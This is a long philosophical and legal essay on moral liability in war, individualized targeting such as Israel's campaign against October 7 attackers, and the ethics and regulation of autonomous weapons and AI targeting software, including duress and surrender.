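1. An army may intentionally kill only people who are sufficiently responsible for an unjust threat.
2. Many soldiers on the unjust side are barely responsible, either because they contribute little or because they have good excuses. An American aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but only 60 to 80 aircraft.
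3. Many civilians are responsible to a similar degree. They pay taxes, vote, supply the army and encourage their sons to enlist.
4. If the bar for liability is high, many of the soldiers are not liable. Their enemies can't tell which ones, so they can't fight without killing people who have kept their rights.
5. If the bar is low enough to include nearly all the soldiers, it includes a great many civilians too.
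6. So the theory must either rule out just wars in practice or permit attacks on civilians that almost everyone condemns.

A hypothetical war shows how bad the low bar for liability could be. A country under attack can win conventionally, but 20,000 innocent people on its own side will die. Or it can destroy the aggressor's economic and political institutions, which will kill 72,000 adults and 18,000 children but nobody on its own side. If all the adults are liable, their deaths don't count against the second plan. The country would then compare only 18,000 innocent deaths with 20,000, and should choose the massacre.

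### How well the replies work

McMahan answers that soldiers and civilians are less alike than Lazar suggests. Most soldiers who never kill anyone have gone armed into a war zone and would kill if they had to, so it is partly luck that they didn't. A single vote or tax payment makes almost no difference to a war, and taxes also pay for many good things. This is convincing for infantrymen and ordinary voters, but less so for a ship's cook and a missile engineer, since the engineer may well be the more dangerous of the two. *Causal Contribution in War*, a discussion on the philosophy site Justice Everywhere, points out that the same activity, such as driving munitions to the front, may contribute a lot in one battle and hardly anything in another.

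McMahan also argues that killing civilians is rarely an effective defence. Shooting a soldier stops him from firing, but killing a taxpayer would normally help only by frightening other people into surrender. Lazar thinks terror can work, and cites the political scientist Robert Pape's finding that seven of thirteen suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003 led to significant policy changes. McMahan can reply that using someone's death to frighten others requires a much stronger justification than stopping an attacker, and perhaps that the victim be culpable. This reply probably justifies protecting most civilians, but it relies mostly on a rule against using people as a means, which someone could accept without accepting McMahan's account of liability.

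The high bar raises the problem of soldiers who are not liable but look like all the others. McMahan supposes that about 95 per cent of the soldiers in an unjust army are liable, and that their opponents have good reason to believe this. He thinks it may be reasonable to shoot one of them without knowing anything else about him. On his view, a harmless soldier killed by mistake is more like a civilian killed as a side effect than a victim of deliberate murder. Lazar had already rejected this comparison, arguing that a man who aims at someone's head and pulls the trigger intends to kill that person. Lazar seems right about the intention, though the shot may still be reasonable.

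McMahan concedes in his reply that, with no information about an individual, his theory also relies on a generalisation about a group. Lazar complains that McMahan has merely halved the group, from all soldiers to all soldiers on the unjust side. Judging individuals therefore differs in practice from judging by category mainly when the attacker knows something about the person he is aiming at.

Cécile Fabre and Helen Frowe suggested to Lazar that even useless soldiers contribute, because they draw fire away from more effective ones. Lazar finds this circular, since it permits killing a man on the ground that we are going to shoot at him. McMahan defends the suggestion, because decoys force an army to disperse its fire and so make the other soldiers more dangerous. His point is fair when the attacking troops can't tell who is harmless. But if a drone operator has good evidence that a particular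 man always fires high, that man no longer draws the operator's fire, and this argument for shooting him no longer applies.

In *Complicitous Liability in War* (2013), Saba Bazargan instead appeals to complicity, arguing that everyone who enlists shares liability for what the army does, however little he contributes, if killing him is necessary to stop an unjust threat. This would explain why even an idle volunteer can be liable. But complicity normally involves willing participation, and a conscript may not be willing. In *Complicity, collectives, and killing in war* (2016), Lazar rejects the claim that complicity makes all soldiers on the unjust side liable but not civilians.

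Justice Everywhere's *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* summarises a more recent proposal that bases liability on the effort a person makes to contribute, whether or not it succeeds. A soldier who shoots at people and misses would be liable. A conscript who deliberately fires high probably would not be, but a civilian who works hard for an unjust war and achieves nothing would also seem to be liable.

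These replies show that the overlap in liability between soldiers and civilians is smaller than Lazar's examples suggest, though liability still does not match who wears a uniform. They also show that a theory of liability need not permit massacres if other moral rules restrain it. This makes the theory worth taking seriously when an army has evidence about a particular person, but does not make it a good general rule for choosing targets.

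### From enemy armies to named enemies

Armies have nonetheless begun to choose some of their targets individually. *Targeted Warfare* (2013), by the American legal scholars Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes, argues that when enemies wear no uniform, a state has to justify using force by pointing to what a particular person has done or is doing. Its decisions to kill or detain then start to resemble a court's rulings on individual responsibility. *The Individualization of War* (2023), a collection edited by Jennifer Welsh, Dapo Akande and David Rodin, treats this as part of a wider change in which individuals have also gained rights under international law and become answerable to international courts.

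There are also practical reasons for the change. A drone can follow one man for days, and a database can link his face to his phone.

Even so, whether the law permits attacking a person depends mostly on his current role rather than his guilt. *"Hunting" the October 7 Attackers* (2026), an analysis on the law and national security website Just Security, describes a dispute over which members of armed groups may be attacked. The United States holds that an army may attack anyone who belongs to such a group, formally or functionally. The ICRC would limit this to members with a continuous combat function, such as fighting or carrying ammunition to the front. On either view, a clerk who registers births for the group's civil administration is not a lawful target merely because of that job.

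### The October 7 list

An army that looks at individuals does not necessarily kill fewer people, as Israel's campaign against the perpetrators of the October 2023 massacre shows. The Wall Street Journal reported on 20 May 2026 that an Israeli task force, reportedly called NILI, was trying to kill or capture every attacker and had already killed hundreds of people involved. The task force used captured videos, facial recognition, intercepted communications and location data to find them. According to Just Security, its targets ranged from senior commanders of Hamas, the armed group that led the attack, to a man who had driven a tractor through the border fence.

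The commanders are legally the easier cases. Ezzedin al-Haddad, whom Israel killed on 15 May, led Hamas's military wing and was reportedly rebuilding it, so he was a lawful target regardless of what he did in 2023. Israel still had to limit harm to others. It dropped 13 bombs on an apartment and a car, also killing his wife, his daughter and several other civilians.

The tractor driver's case is different. If he now belongs to the group's fighting wing, Israel may attack him for that reason. If he took part once, went home and has stayed out of the fighting since, Just Security's analysis implies that he is a civilian again. Israel may arrest and try him, but it may not kill him for what he did. His past can help to show that he is still a fighter, but it isn't enough on its own.

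Israeli military lawyers reportedly largely agreed, and commanders rejected some proposed strikes on the ground that lethal force must be preventive rather than punitive. An army spokesperson responded that the policy was to act against all participants in the massacre, whether or not they belonged to a terrorist organisation, and that the army followed international law in doing so. The defence minister, Israel Katz, said of those who had led the massacre, "They are all marked for death, everywhere." Just Security concludes that many of the strikes are almost certainly lawful, but that some may not be if the reports are accurate.

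So a list based on guilt endangers the tractor driver, whom a rule based on membership might protect. McMahan's theory does not support the list either, because on his view nobody, not even a culpable supporter of the war, can be liable to a killing that would do no good. In *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War* (2011) he also resists the suggestion that an attacker's desert helps to justify harming him in self-defence. If the driver no longer threatens anyone, he is not liable to be killed, though he may deserve a long prison sentence.

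An army that collects evidence about each person's conduct to spare the reluctant will also learn who was cruel or enthusiastic. After a massacre, its soldiers and voters may care much more about finding the cruel than about sparing the reluctant. This is a serious objection to gathering such evidence, even if the theory behind it is sound.

### What an AI agent would have to consider

An AI agent that followed McMahan would need to know more than whether someone was an enemy. The first six rows of the table are the factors he lists as affecting liability, and the last row follows from his distinction between liability and desert.

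| Fact about the person | Which way it counts |
|---|---|
| How much wrongful harm will probably occur unless someone stops him | More expected harm increases liability |
| How much he contributes to that harm | A small contribution reduces liability |
| Whether he could foresee the harm, and whether he intends it or is merely careless | Intention increases liability; if he could not have foreseen the harm, he may not be liable at all |
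| Whether he has an excuse, such as threats, ignorance or youth | A good excuse reduces liability but seldom removes it |
| Whether somebody else is more responsible | This reduces his liability, and may remove it if the harm can fall on the other person instead |
| Whether harming him would reduce the danger | If it would not, he is not liable, however bad his conduct |
| What he did in the past | This matters for a trial; for an attack, it matters only as evidence of what he will do next |

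A single hostility score would hide most of these differences. Blocking the scam worker's messages would protect somebody's savings, but prosecuting her would do little to stop her captors, who are far more responsible. The agent would therefore have to assess each action separately.

The agent would also need to know whether its own side was in the right. Under McMahan's theory, an invading army should not fight at all, however carefully it chooses its targets. Few governments would deploy a system that might conclude they should not be fighting, so in practice each side would instruct its system to assume that its cause was just. McMahan would like an impartial international court to rule on such questions, but no such court exists. Without one, both armies could run the same software and each could classify the other's soldiers as the wrongdoers.

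Suppose, finally, that the conscript's country is the aggressor and that the defenders intercept a call in which he tells his mother that he always fires high. This suggests that he contributes less to the danger than the men beside him, and if the defenders can wait safely or offer him a chance to surrender, they should. If he had instead boasted about enjoying the war, they would not need to take as many risks to spare him. But the boast would not make killing him more useful, so the agent should not move him up the target list because of it.

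## The case against letting machines judge people at all

Some philosophers think that no machine should decide whom to kill, even if it would pick the same people a careful human soldier would. Their argument therefore can't depend on machines' mistakes, which engineers may reduce.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) defines an autonomous weapon, roughly, as one that chooses its own targets and is complex enough that nobody can be sure what it will attack, even when it works perfectly. He expects such weapons to struggle for a long time to tell fighters from civilians in a city. He concedes that they may identify submarines, aircraft or tanks in a defined area very reliably, perhaps better than people do, but he still wants a treaty to ban them.

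### Killing someone as a person

Sparrow takes his main premise from Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972). Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at him "as a subject", and that he should be able to recognise himself as its object. Sparrow infers that enemies must treat each other as persons even while trying to kill each other. A soldier does this by attending to the facts that make a man a legitimate target, and by granting that the man might have had a right not to be attacked if he had been a civilian.

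This only requires that somebody decide that the conscript in the trench should die. The soldier doesn't need to know his name or why he is there. Sparrow argues that when an autonomous weapon selects the conscript, in a sense nobody makes that decision, and that this seems profoundly disrespectful.

Sparrow himself raises the obvious objection that a robot without moral agency is arguably just a tool, so the officer who launches it is the one who kills. The officer doesn't know whom it will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. When a soldier lays a landmine, it isn't even settled who the victim will be. If these weapons are compatible with respect, an autonomous drone may be too. One could reply that they are all disrespectful, and Sparrow notes that mines and anonymous long-range killing do make people uneasy. But that reply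 would condemn much of modern warfare, whether or not a machine chose the targets.

Sparrow's partial answer is that people who praise robots for making complex decisions can't easily also claim that robots merely carry out their commanders' intentions. But he accepts that some of the weapons now in development probably have no agency at all. For those, he relies on convention instead. Societies differ about what counts as desecrating a corpse, but desecration is wrong everywhere because it expresses contempt. Sparrow thinks most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin, and he cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to the idea. He admits that relying on convention makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than their critics might like.

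Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, expect the convention to change. Shoppers were reluctant to use self-checkout tills and then got used to them, and few people now think artillery more disrespectful than killing face to face. Simpson and Müller are probably right about the psychology. Sparrow could reply that people also get used to things that are wrong, but this would be weak coming from him, because on his fallback view the disrespect depends largely on the convention.

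### What soldiers give up, and to whom

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, look for a deeper basis for the case against letting machines judge people. They assume that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight, and explain this equality as an exchange of rights.

Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, because they protect other people's rights. Supporting an institution can mean giving up certain claims against the people who work for it. A foreign policeman who gives a tourist a proper order does not wrong her, because she has ceded to him her right not to be ordered about. Similarly, a soldier cedes his right not to be targeted, but only to enemy soldiers who serve a basically just state and follow the rules of war, since waiving it completely would allow anybody to kill him.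 Those enemy soldiers cede the same right to him.

By ceding the right, he gives the enemy a permission, and only an agent capable of having duties can hold one. Skerker and colleagues list ten conditions for being such an agent. It must, for example, have interests of its own and be able to act voluntarily, respond to reasons and judge when not to insist on its rights. A landlord makes that kind of judgment if she delays evicting a tenant who has fallen behind on rent because of a serious illness.

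A machine fails the test, they argue, because it can't appreciate what a life is worth to the person living it. People learn this from having projects of their own and from knowing that they will die. A weapon might follow the laws of war better than any soldier and still not understand that they are moral rules, unlike the rules for navigating a small boat. Soldiers therefore cede no rights to it. An officer also can't pass on his own permission to kill, just as an accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm. The same reasoning rules out sending trained dogs, children or sadists into battle.

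Opponents of machine judgment can distinguish it from a human's use of long-range weapons. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he makes the decision and can feel its weight. He doesn't need to know anything about them except that they matter as much as he does.

The answer works only if the robot, rather than the officer, selects the target. Skerker and colleagues grant that an unsophisticated weapon is merely the means by which a human kills, so their objection doesn't apply to landmines, or presumably to a crude drone that dives at any heat source. It is odd that the objection exempts the weapons that detect least about their victims. Skerker and colleagues could condemn these weapons as indiscriminate, but that is a different complaint. Their claims are also fairly modest. They aim to explain why many people find killing by robot grotesque, and one of the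 three does not share the feeling that being killed by a robot is worse than being killed by a terrorist.

### The conscript ceded nothing

Skerker and colleagues' account of the exchange covers only volunteers, which leaves out a large share of the soldiers in many wars. They say that explaining why conscripts must accept the same rules would take a "more complex argument", which they do not give.

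The missing argument is hard to supply. The duty to support just foreign institutions doesn't depend on enlisting, so conscripts have it too. But civilians also have it, and on this account they cede only their claim against dying as a proportionate side effect of an attack. Soldiers become direct targets because they accept a role when they enlist, and a man who joined to stay out of prison hardly accepted it. Sparrow makes a similar point about civilians who would rather have robots in their village than frightened, heavily armed nineteen-year-olds. He thinks their consent counts for little because somebody has forced them to choose between two threats.

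Skerker and colleagues add in a footnote that, on Nagel's view, an attacker respects a man by targeting him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, but not by targeting him for his ethnicity or for being in a certain area. But the conscript is in the trench mainly because his government sent him.

If the conscript has ceded nothing, a human soldier has no ceded permission to shoot him either, and this argument no longer distinguishes the soldier from the machine. If killing him is still permissible, something else must justify it, perhaps that he is liable in McMahan's sense or that killing him is the lesser evil. Neither justification obviously depends on who or what does the killing. A liable person has not handed anyone in particular his right not to be killed, so it is hard to see why he would keep that right against machines.

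One could reply that only someone with the right authority may inflict certain harms. A murderer may be liable to imprisonment, but his neighbour may not imprison him. This may be the best way to repair the argument from ceded rights, but its defenders would have to explain why killing in war is more like punishment than like self-defence, which needs no special authority. Without that explanation, the argument gives volunteers a better complaint against killer robots than it gives conscripts, though one would expect roughly the reverse.

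### Machines and real soldiers

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and isn't swayed by fear or anger. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such soldier exists. Bias, emotion and exhaustion distort people's decisions, especially in combat.

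Heller's point is a strong reply to anyone who opposes autonomous weapons because they make mistakes. It also somewhat weakens the argument from respect. Skerker and colleagues require only that the killer be *capable* of feeling the weight of what he does, and they accept that an experienced soldier may kill without much emotion. The sergeant who shot Robert Graves's bathing German would therefore meet their requirement. But it is unclear what the German gained from a capacity that the sergeant may never have used. The German did have some chance of mercy, since Graves himself had declined to shoot, but software instructed to spare bathing soldiers would have given him a better chance.

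Simpson and Müller think the main question is whether autonomous weapons distribute risk fairly. They compare such a weapon to a bridge. Nobody can build a bridge that will survive every flood, so a regulator decides how reliable it has to be, and engineers and drivers must keep within those limits. An autonomous weapon would have to endanger civilians on the other side less than an all-human army would, and as little as the technology allows.

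Simpson and Müller defend the use of good autonomous weapons against the complaint that a rich country would be shifting risk from its own soldiers to foreign civilians. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy cuts the deaths to 11, but makes a million people five times less safe than before. Another removes the risk for half the population and halves it for everyone else, leaving 10 deaths. The second policy is unequal, but it makes nobody less safe. Simpson and Müller think good autonomous weapons would be like the second policy, with the soldiers who stay at home in the half that faces no risk.

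Sparrow doubts that human performance is the right standard. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, the fact that other soldiers kill three is no defence. That seems right about the soldier, but a government choosing between two forces that will both make mistakes has to compare them.

A bigger difficulty is that Simpson and Müller count only civilians. For simplicity, they assume that combatants have no complaint about being killed, and they invite readers who disagree to adjust the argument. That adjustment could change the result. Suppose human troops would kill 100 civilians and 1,000 conscripts, while drones would kill 60 civilians and 1,300 conscripts because they often miss attempts to surrender. The drones look better if only civilians count. But if many of those conscripts have done nothing to lose their rights, the drones fail the first condition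 for those men.

Simpson and Müller are more persuasive about responsibility. Sparrow had argued that nobody could fairly take the blame for a war crime by a sufficiently autonomous robot. They reply with the case of Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and sent them to fight. The children were not fully responsible for the killings they carried out, but Kony was, because he armed them. A general who deploys a robot that isn't competent to choose targets is responsible in the same way.

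### Does it matter how the machine judges?

Skerker and colleagues argue that an autonomous weapon has no permission to target anyone, whether it judges people by category or individually, because soldiers have not ceded any rights to it.

On Sparrow's view, the rule a drone is given may matter. An officer who sends a drone to attack anyone in enemy uniform in a particular trench has decided what makes those men targets, and the drone only has to find them. If he tells it to attack only men who are sufficiently responsible for the war, he leaves most of the decision to the machine, which must work out what responsibility requires and which excuses are good enough. The second drone is much harder to describe as a tool that carries out his intentions. Sparrow also doubts that any computer short of human-level intelligence could apply ideas such as intention and justice. Language models now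 discuss these ideas fluently, so his doubt looks weaker than it did in 2016, but fluency doesn't show whether they understand what killing someone means.

So opponents of machine judgment have more reason to worry about individual judgment than about category judgment, at least when the machine uses it to decide whom to kill. They have much less reason to object if individual judgment only helps decide whom to spare, because a drone may leave an enemy alone whether or not he has given up any right.

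### Software that recommends or blocks

If a human chooses the target, neither argument applies directly, since somebody with the right capacities has made the decision. But the reason for requiring a human was to have someone acknowledge what makes this person a target. An operator who approves a name in a few seconds doesn't do that, which is one of the complaints about the AI-generated target lists that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. The operator also needs more from the software than a hostility score of 0.87, which contains nothing about the man to acknowledge. A description such as "carrying a rifle in the forward trench" at least gives the operator a reason to check and possibly reject.

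Sparrow argues against having software handle the easy cases and pass the hard ones to a person. Recognising a hard moral case takes the same judgment as resolving it, so a machine that can't be trusted to resolve hard cases can't be trusted to spot them either. This goes a little too far, because a machine can follow a simple instruction such as "ask a human whenever anyone has his hands up". But the argument does apply to coercion, which often leaves no such visible sign.

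Nagel's principle covers anything we intentionally do to another person, so in theory it also protects the clerk and the scam worker. In practice, few people feel insulted when software holds a payment or hides a post, and if respect is partly conventional, their reaction helps determine whether the treatment is disrespectful. The argument from ceded rights is weaker here too. The clerk probably clicked to accept terms that allow automated moderation, which is more agreement than the conscript gave. But if the armed group ordered him to open the page, that agreement means little. The objection becomes more serious as the harm grows. If a bank's software reports the scam worker to the police and no employee looks at her case, a machine has in effect accused her of a crime.

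### What the Red Cross wants to ban

The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion mainly through law. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it argues that humans must decide whether an attack is lawful, and that with an autonomous weapon they must do so when they switch it on. The commander must be confident that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it. That is feasible when the target is a warship or a tank, which will normally still be a military target an hour later. But a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender by then, and a weapon that matches heat or movement to a stored profile may not detect the change.

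This objection is partly that machines treat people too coarsely. A machine that was better at noticing individual circumstances would partly answer it, but no such improvement would satisfy Skerker and colleagues.

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects users can't adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. One of its officials stressed to reporters that it isn't seeking to ban them all (Al-Monitor, August 2026). In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it proposed forbidding any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. It also warned that armed groups might acquire such weapons and that police might use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Another ICRC paper, *A Key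 Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), cites the ban on blinding lasers as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before its use becomes widespread.

The ICRC's proposed line would fall in some surprising places. If a drone operator selects the conscript on a screen and lets the software steer the drone into him, the drone isn't autonomous under the ICRC's definition, because a human chose the target. If the operator sends it to circle over the trench and attack anyone it detects, the ban would apply. But if the same conscript were driving a tank, an autonomous drone could still attack the tank, subject to limits on where and for how long the drone operated, and he could be killed without anyone having chosen him. The line is easier to justify as a way of avoiding unlawful strikes than as a way of respecting the people killed.

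The best-known reports from Ukraine concern attacks of this last kind. In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that Ukrainian Saker Scout drones were finding and attacking Russian targets without human assistance, and might be killing people that way. The drones were meant mainly for attacking vehicles such as tanks. Sparrow had identified one military reason for such weapons years earlier: an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot.

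### Geneva, November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons. The treaty's expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026 after three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript. The July draft contained no ban on weapons aimed at people and had lost a limit on other targets. The ICRC said these omissions significantly undermined the text, but still thought it good enough to start negotiations.

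In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who wants a treaty, describes how the review conference in Geneva failed to start negotiations. A clear majority of states initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of these words, and by 3.30 a.m. they had been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its content and legal force open. Løvold holds both Russia and the United States responsible.

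The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. On 3 December its law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which again called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. For now, an army that lets a machine choose which men in a trench to attack must follow the existing law of war, under which a conscript is a lawful target unless he is *hors de combat*.

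## The case for using circumstances only to reduce harm

A machine that uses what it knows about people only to treat them more gently avoids many of the objections to letting machines judge individuals. The rule for such a machine has three parts:

1. Membership or threat decides whom the system may recommend stopping, and sets the most force or the heaviest penalty it may recommend.
2. Evidence about a person's circumstances, such as his age or threats against him, may lower that recommendation. It may never raise it or add anybody to the list.
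3. The recommendation must still be enough to stop the threat, unless a human decides to accept the extra risk.

Testers could check fairly easily whether personal information makes the result harsher. They would run the system on each case with and without that information and compare the results. They wouldn't need to know whether anyone in the test data had really acted under coercion.

The rule's weakest point is the word "threat". A fanatic may well be more dangerous than a reluctant conscript, so an engineer could use evidence of cruelty or enthusiasm to predict danger, and the rule's second part would then have no effect. To prevent this, the system has to assess threat from what a person is doing, can do or is preparing to do, and ignore the person's character, even though this will sometimes make its predictions less accurate.

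People who disagree about soldiers' rights can still accept the rule that an adversary's circumstances should be used only to reduce harm. This is because Walzer lets soldiers hold their fire, and McMahan asks them to take some risks to spare people with good excuses.

### Necessity

The law of war already contains something like this rule in the principle of military necessity. Blum (2010) explains in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* that the Lieber Code of 1863 used necessity both to permit force and to limit it. An army could take measures that were indispensable for winning and otherwise lawful. In practice, though, lawyers have seldom read the principle as protecting enemy soldiers.

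In 2009 the ICRC tried to change this with its guidance on direct participation in hostilities. Section IX states that force, even against people whom an army may lawfully attack, must not exceed what is "actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose". One example is an unarmed civilian sitting in a restaurant who uses a mobile phone to send targeting information to an attacking air force. He has probably lost his protection from attack. But if his enemies firmly control the area, they may be able to arrest him without added danger to anyone, and in that case they should not kill him.

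The ICRC expected this limit to change little in large battles and to matter more where an army controls the ground. It thought the limit might be decisive when soldiers pursue selected individuals in conditions that resemble policing. It did not ask soldiers to take extra risks to capture an armed enemy alive.

The experts the ICRC consulted were divided. Some held that an army may kill only if capture is impossible, and others that it has no duty to capture at all. But the ICRC reports that nobody claimed soldiers must accept increased risks for the enemy's sake, or that they may kill when there is manifestly no need. Blum is less encouraging, and says the experts rejected a less-harmful-means test altogether.

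Neither the principle nor the guidance mentions reluctance to fight. Whether killing a soldier is necessary depends on what else would work, whatever his reasons for fighting. Coercion can still matter indirectly, because a soldier whose own side is keeping him in the trench may be more willing to leave. If the defenders have intercepted the conscript's call to his mother, they have some reason to think he would accept an offer to surrender, so killing him seems less necessary.

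### Must an army capture when it can?

In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, Goodman (2013) argues that treaty law already contains a limited duty to capture. He bases this on Additional Protocol I, which bans unnecessary suffering and protects defenceless fighters. His version of the duty follows a maxim of Jean Pictet, a former vice president of the ICRC, that it is better to capture than to wound, and better to wound than to kill. Goodman limits the duty to manifestly unnecessary killings, where capturing or wounding the enemy instead would not endanger the attackers.

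In one of his examples, a special forces unit finds an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned and shoots him, although it could easily seize him. In another, a platoon traps a fighter at the bottom of a well. He has a handgun but no food or rope, and the platoon drops in three grenades because waiting would be inconvenient. In a third, officials conclude that capturing a man would be militarily easier than killing him, but order his death because holding him would harm diplomatic relations.

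Schmitt (2013), in *Wound, capture, or kill*, replies that existing law contains no duty to wound or capture instead of killing. However, he would treat a fighter whom the enemy has "effectively captured" as *hors de combat*, and he admits that this would often produce the same result as Goodman's rule. Schmitt's approach would presumably protect the commander in the shower, but the man in the well is a harder case for it because the man is still armed.

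Other military lawyers make no such concession. In *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* (2013), Corn, Blank and colleagues argue that soldiers may use lethal force as a first resort against any identified enemy fighter who is not yet out of action. Goodman acknowledged on Lawfare that his critics' view is dominant. An army could still build a preference for capture into its software, but it would be doing more than most of these lawyers think the law requires.

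A duty to capture may not help the conscript much if only a drone is watching him. Somebody would have to cross open ground to capture him, and if that is dangerous, Goodman's duty no longer applies.

### A soldier who threatens nobody

Blum goes further than Goodman and wants to change whom armies may attack. She would presume that soldiers are dangerous, as the law does now, but allow evidence to rebut the presumption. An attacker with reason to believe that a particular soldier posed little or no threat would have to hold fire. She would want attackers to capture or disable the rest rather than kill them, where feasible.

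Blum assesses threat by role, time and place. An enemy may lawfully attack an army cook, but probably not a contractor's cook who does the same work. A pilot is dangerous in his aircraft but not while he is asleep or on leave. Bosnian Serb forces shelled a parking lot in Sarajevo where soldiers were playing football in front of about 200 spectators. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia based its conviction on the harm to civilians and found nothing unlawful in aiming at the players. Blum thinks deliberately killing the players should be wrong too.

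Blum draws no line between conscripts and volunteers, because she thinks members of either group may be dangerous or harmless. Her proposal therefore protects a conscript who is asleep behind the lines, but not one in a trench unless the attackers know he is deliberately firing over their heads. The further claim that attackers should use less force against a soldier because he was coerced depends on McMahan's argument about excuses as well as Blum's about threat.

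Janina Dill objects that any rule based on individual threat would be too vague to guide soldiers. Blum replies in Opinio Juris' *LJIL Symposium* (2013) that soldiers already make far more complex targeting decisions than they used to. To avoid killing civilians, armies have learned to work out who a person is and what he does, and they could use the same intelligence to notice a harmless soldier. This argument is more persuasive for drone operators than for infantry.

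Blum concedes that her tests would make fighting more burdensome, that some armies would ignore them, and that others might avoid buying precise weapons so they wouldn't be held to a higher standard. She suggests that armies with the means could adopt the tests voluntarily, and would drop or revise them if they made it impossible to fight effectively. She also notes that when a soldier's attacker is a drone, it's unclear whom the soldier threatens. If he threatens nobody, then almost every soldier within range of a drone counts as harmless. A sensible version of the test therefore has to count the danger a soldier poses to people elsewhere.

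### What courts do about duress

Courts have much more practice than armies at weighing coercion. In July 1995 Dražen Erdemović, a young soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helped shoot hundreds of unarmed Muslim men at a farm near Srebrenica. He said that when he first refused, the others told him to line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them. He thought he had killed about seventy people.

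Erdemović pleaded guilty before the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In 1996 the trial judges sentenced him to ten years and gave him no credit for duress, because nothing corroborated his story. The appeals judges ruled in 1997, by three votes to two, that duress can never fully excuse a soldier who kills innocent people, though it can reduce his sentence. Antonio Cassese, who dissented, thought duress might excuse him if the victims would have died whatever he did. The appeals judges also found that Erdemović hadn't understood his plea, so they sent the case back. In 1998 new judges accepted that he had faced a real risk of death if he disobeyed and gave him five years.

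The International Criminal Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, is more generous. Article 31 makes duress a full defence, even to killing, but only under these conditions:

- the threat is of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the accused or someone else;
- the accused acts necessarily and reasonably to avoid it;
- he doesn't intend to cause a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid.

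Dominic Ongwen did not meet the conditions for a defence of duress. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted him in Uganda as a boy on his way to school, and he rose to command one of its brigades. In February 2021 the International Criminal Court convicted him of 61 crimes, including murder, sexual slavery and using children as soldiers. The judges found that he had not been under a threat of imminent death when he committed them. He had sometimes disobeyed Kony, and he had passed up chances to leave that other commanders took. But the judges also considered what the group had done to him as a child, and sentenced him to 25 years rather than life. The appeals judges upheld the conviction and the sentence in 2022.

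In both cases, the judges rejected coercion as a defence but shortened the sentence because of it, which is consistent with the harm-reducing rule. Yet courts also use personal facts to lengthen sentences. Ongwen's judges treated the cruelty of some of his crimes as a reason for a longer sentence. If a court may use personal facts against someone, one could ask why a targeting system may not.

The main reason is that a court can find out much more and let the accused answer. Ongwen's trial lasted more than four years. Psychiatrists testified about his state of mind, former fighters described life in the group, and his lawyers could challenge all of it. The judges were also judging past events. A targeting system has fragments of evidence about somebody who doesn't know it is assessing him, and it has to predict what he will do next.

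Blum and Heymann (2010), in *Law and Policy of Targeted Killing*, similarly contrast courts with governments that kill suspected terrorists. The suspect gets no warning and no chance to defend himself, and no impartial body assesses his guilt. In the Israeli procedure they describe, intelligence officers identify the target as an active terrorist and a senior politician approves the plan, with no outside review. They recall that in 1973 Israeli agents in Lillehammer, Norway, killed a Moroccan waiter after mistaking him for a member of the group behind the Munich Olympics massacre.

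Courts can also correct themselves. Erdemović's first judges didn't credit his story, but later judges did, and they could halve his sentence because he was still alive. This is perhaps the best argument for treating leniency and severity differently. If a system wrongly spares an eager volunteer who is later captured, a court can still try him for any crimes he has committed, but no court can help a coerced man whom the system has wrongly killed.

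### Surrendering to a machine

Surrender is one fact about an individual that all four positions require a machine to respect. Even a system that otherwise treats every soldier alike has to detect when one of them surrenders, because Article 41 then protects him.

Recognising surrender is harder than recognising a uniform. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) analyses surrender as a set of intentions. A surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so clear that missing it would be negligent. The signals vary with the setting. Tank crews typically reverse the turret, open the hatches and climb out, while fighter pilots have no widely agreed signal.

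Soldiers may also pretend to surrender. If a robot spared everyone who raised his hands, troops could raise theirs whenever it flew over and pick up their rifles when it left. That would be a war crime, but the robot might not recognise it as one. If soldiers surrender sincerely but nobody ever comes to collect them, Sparrow thinks they may rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Their enemies may then start to regard every surrender to a robot as a trick.

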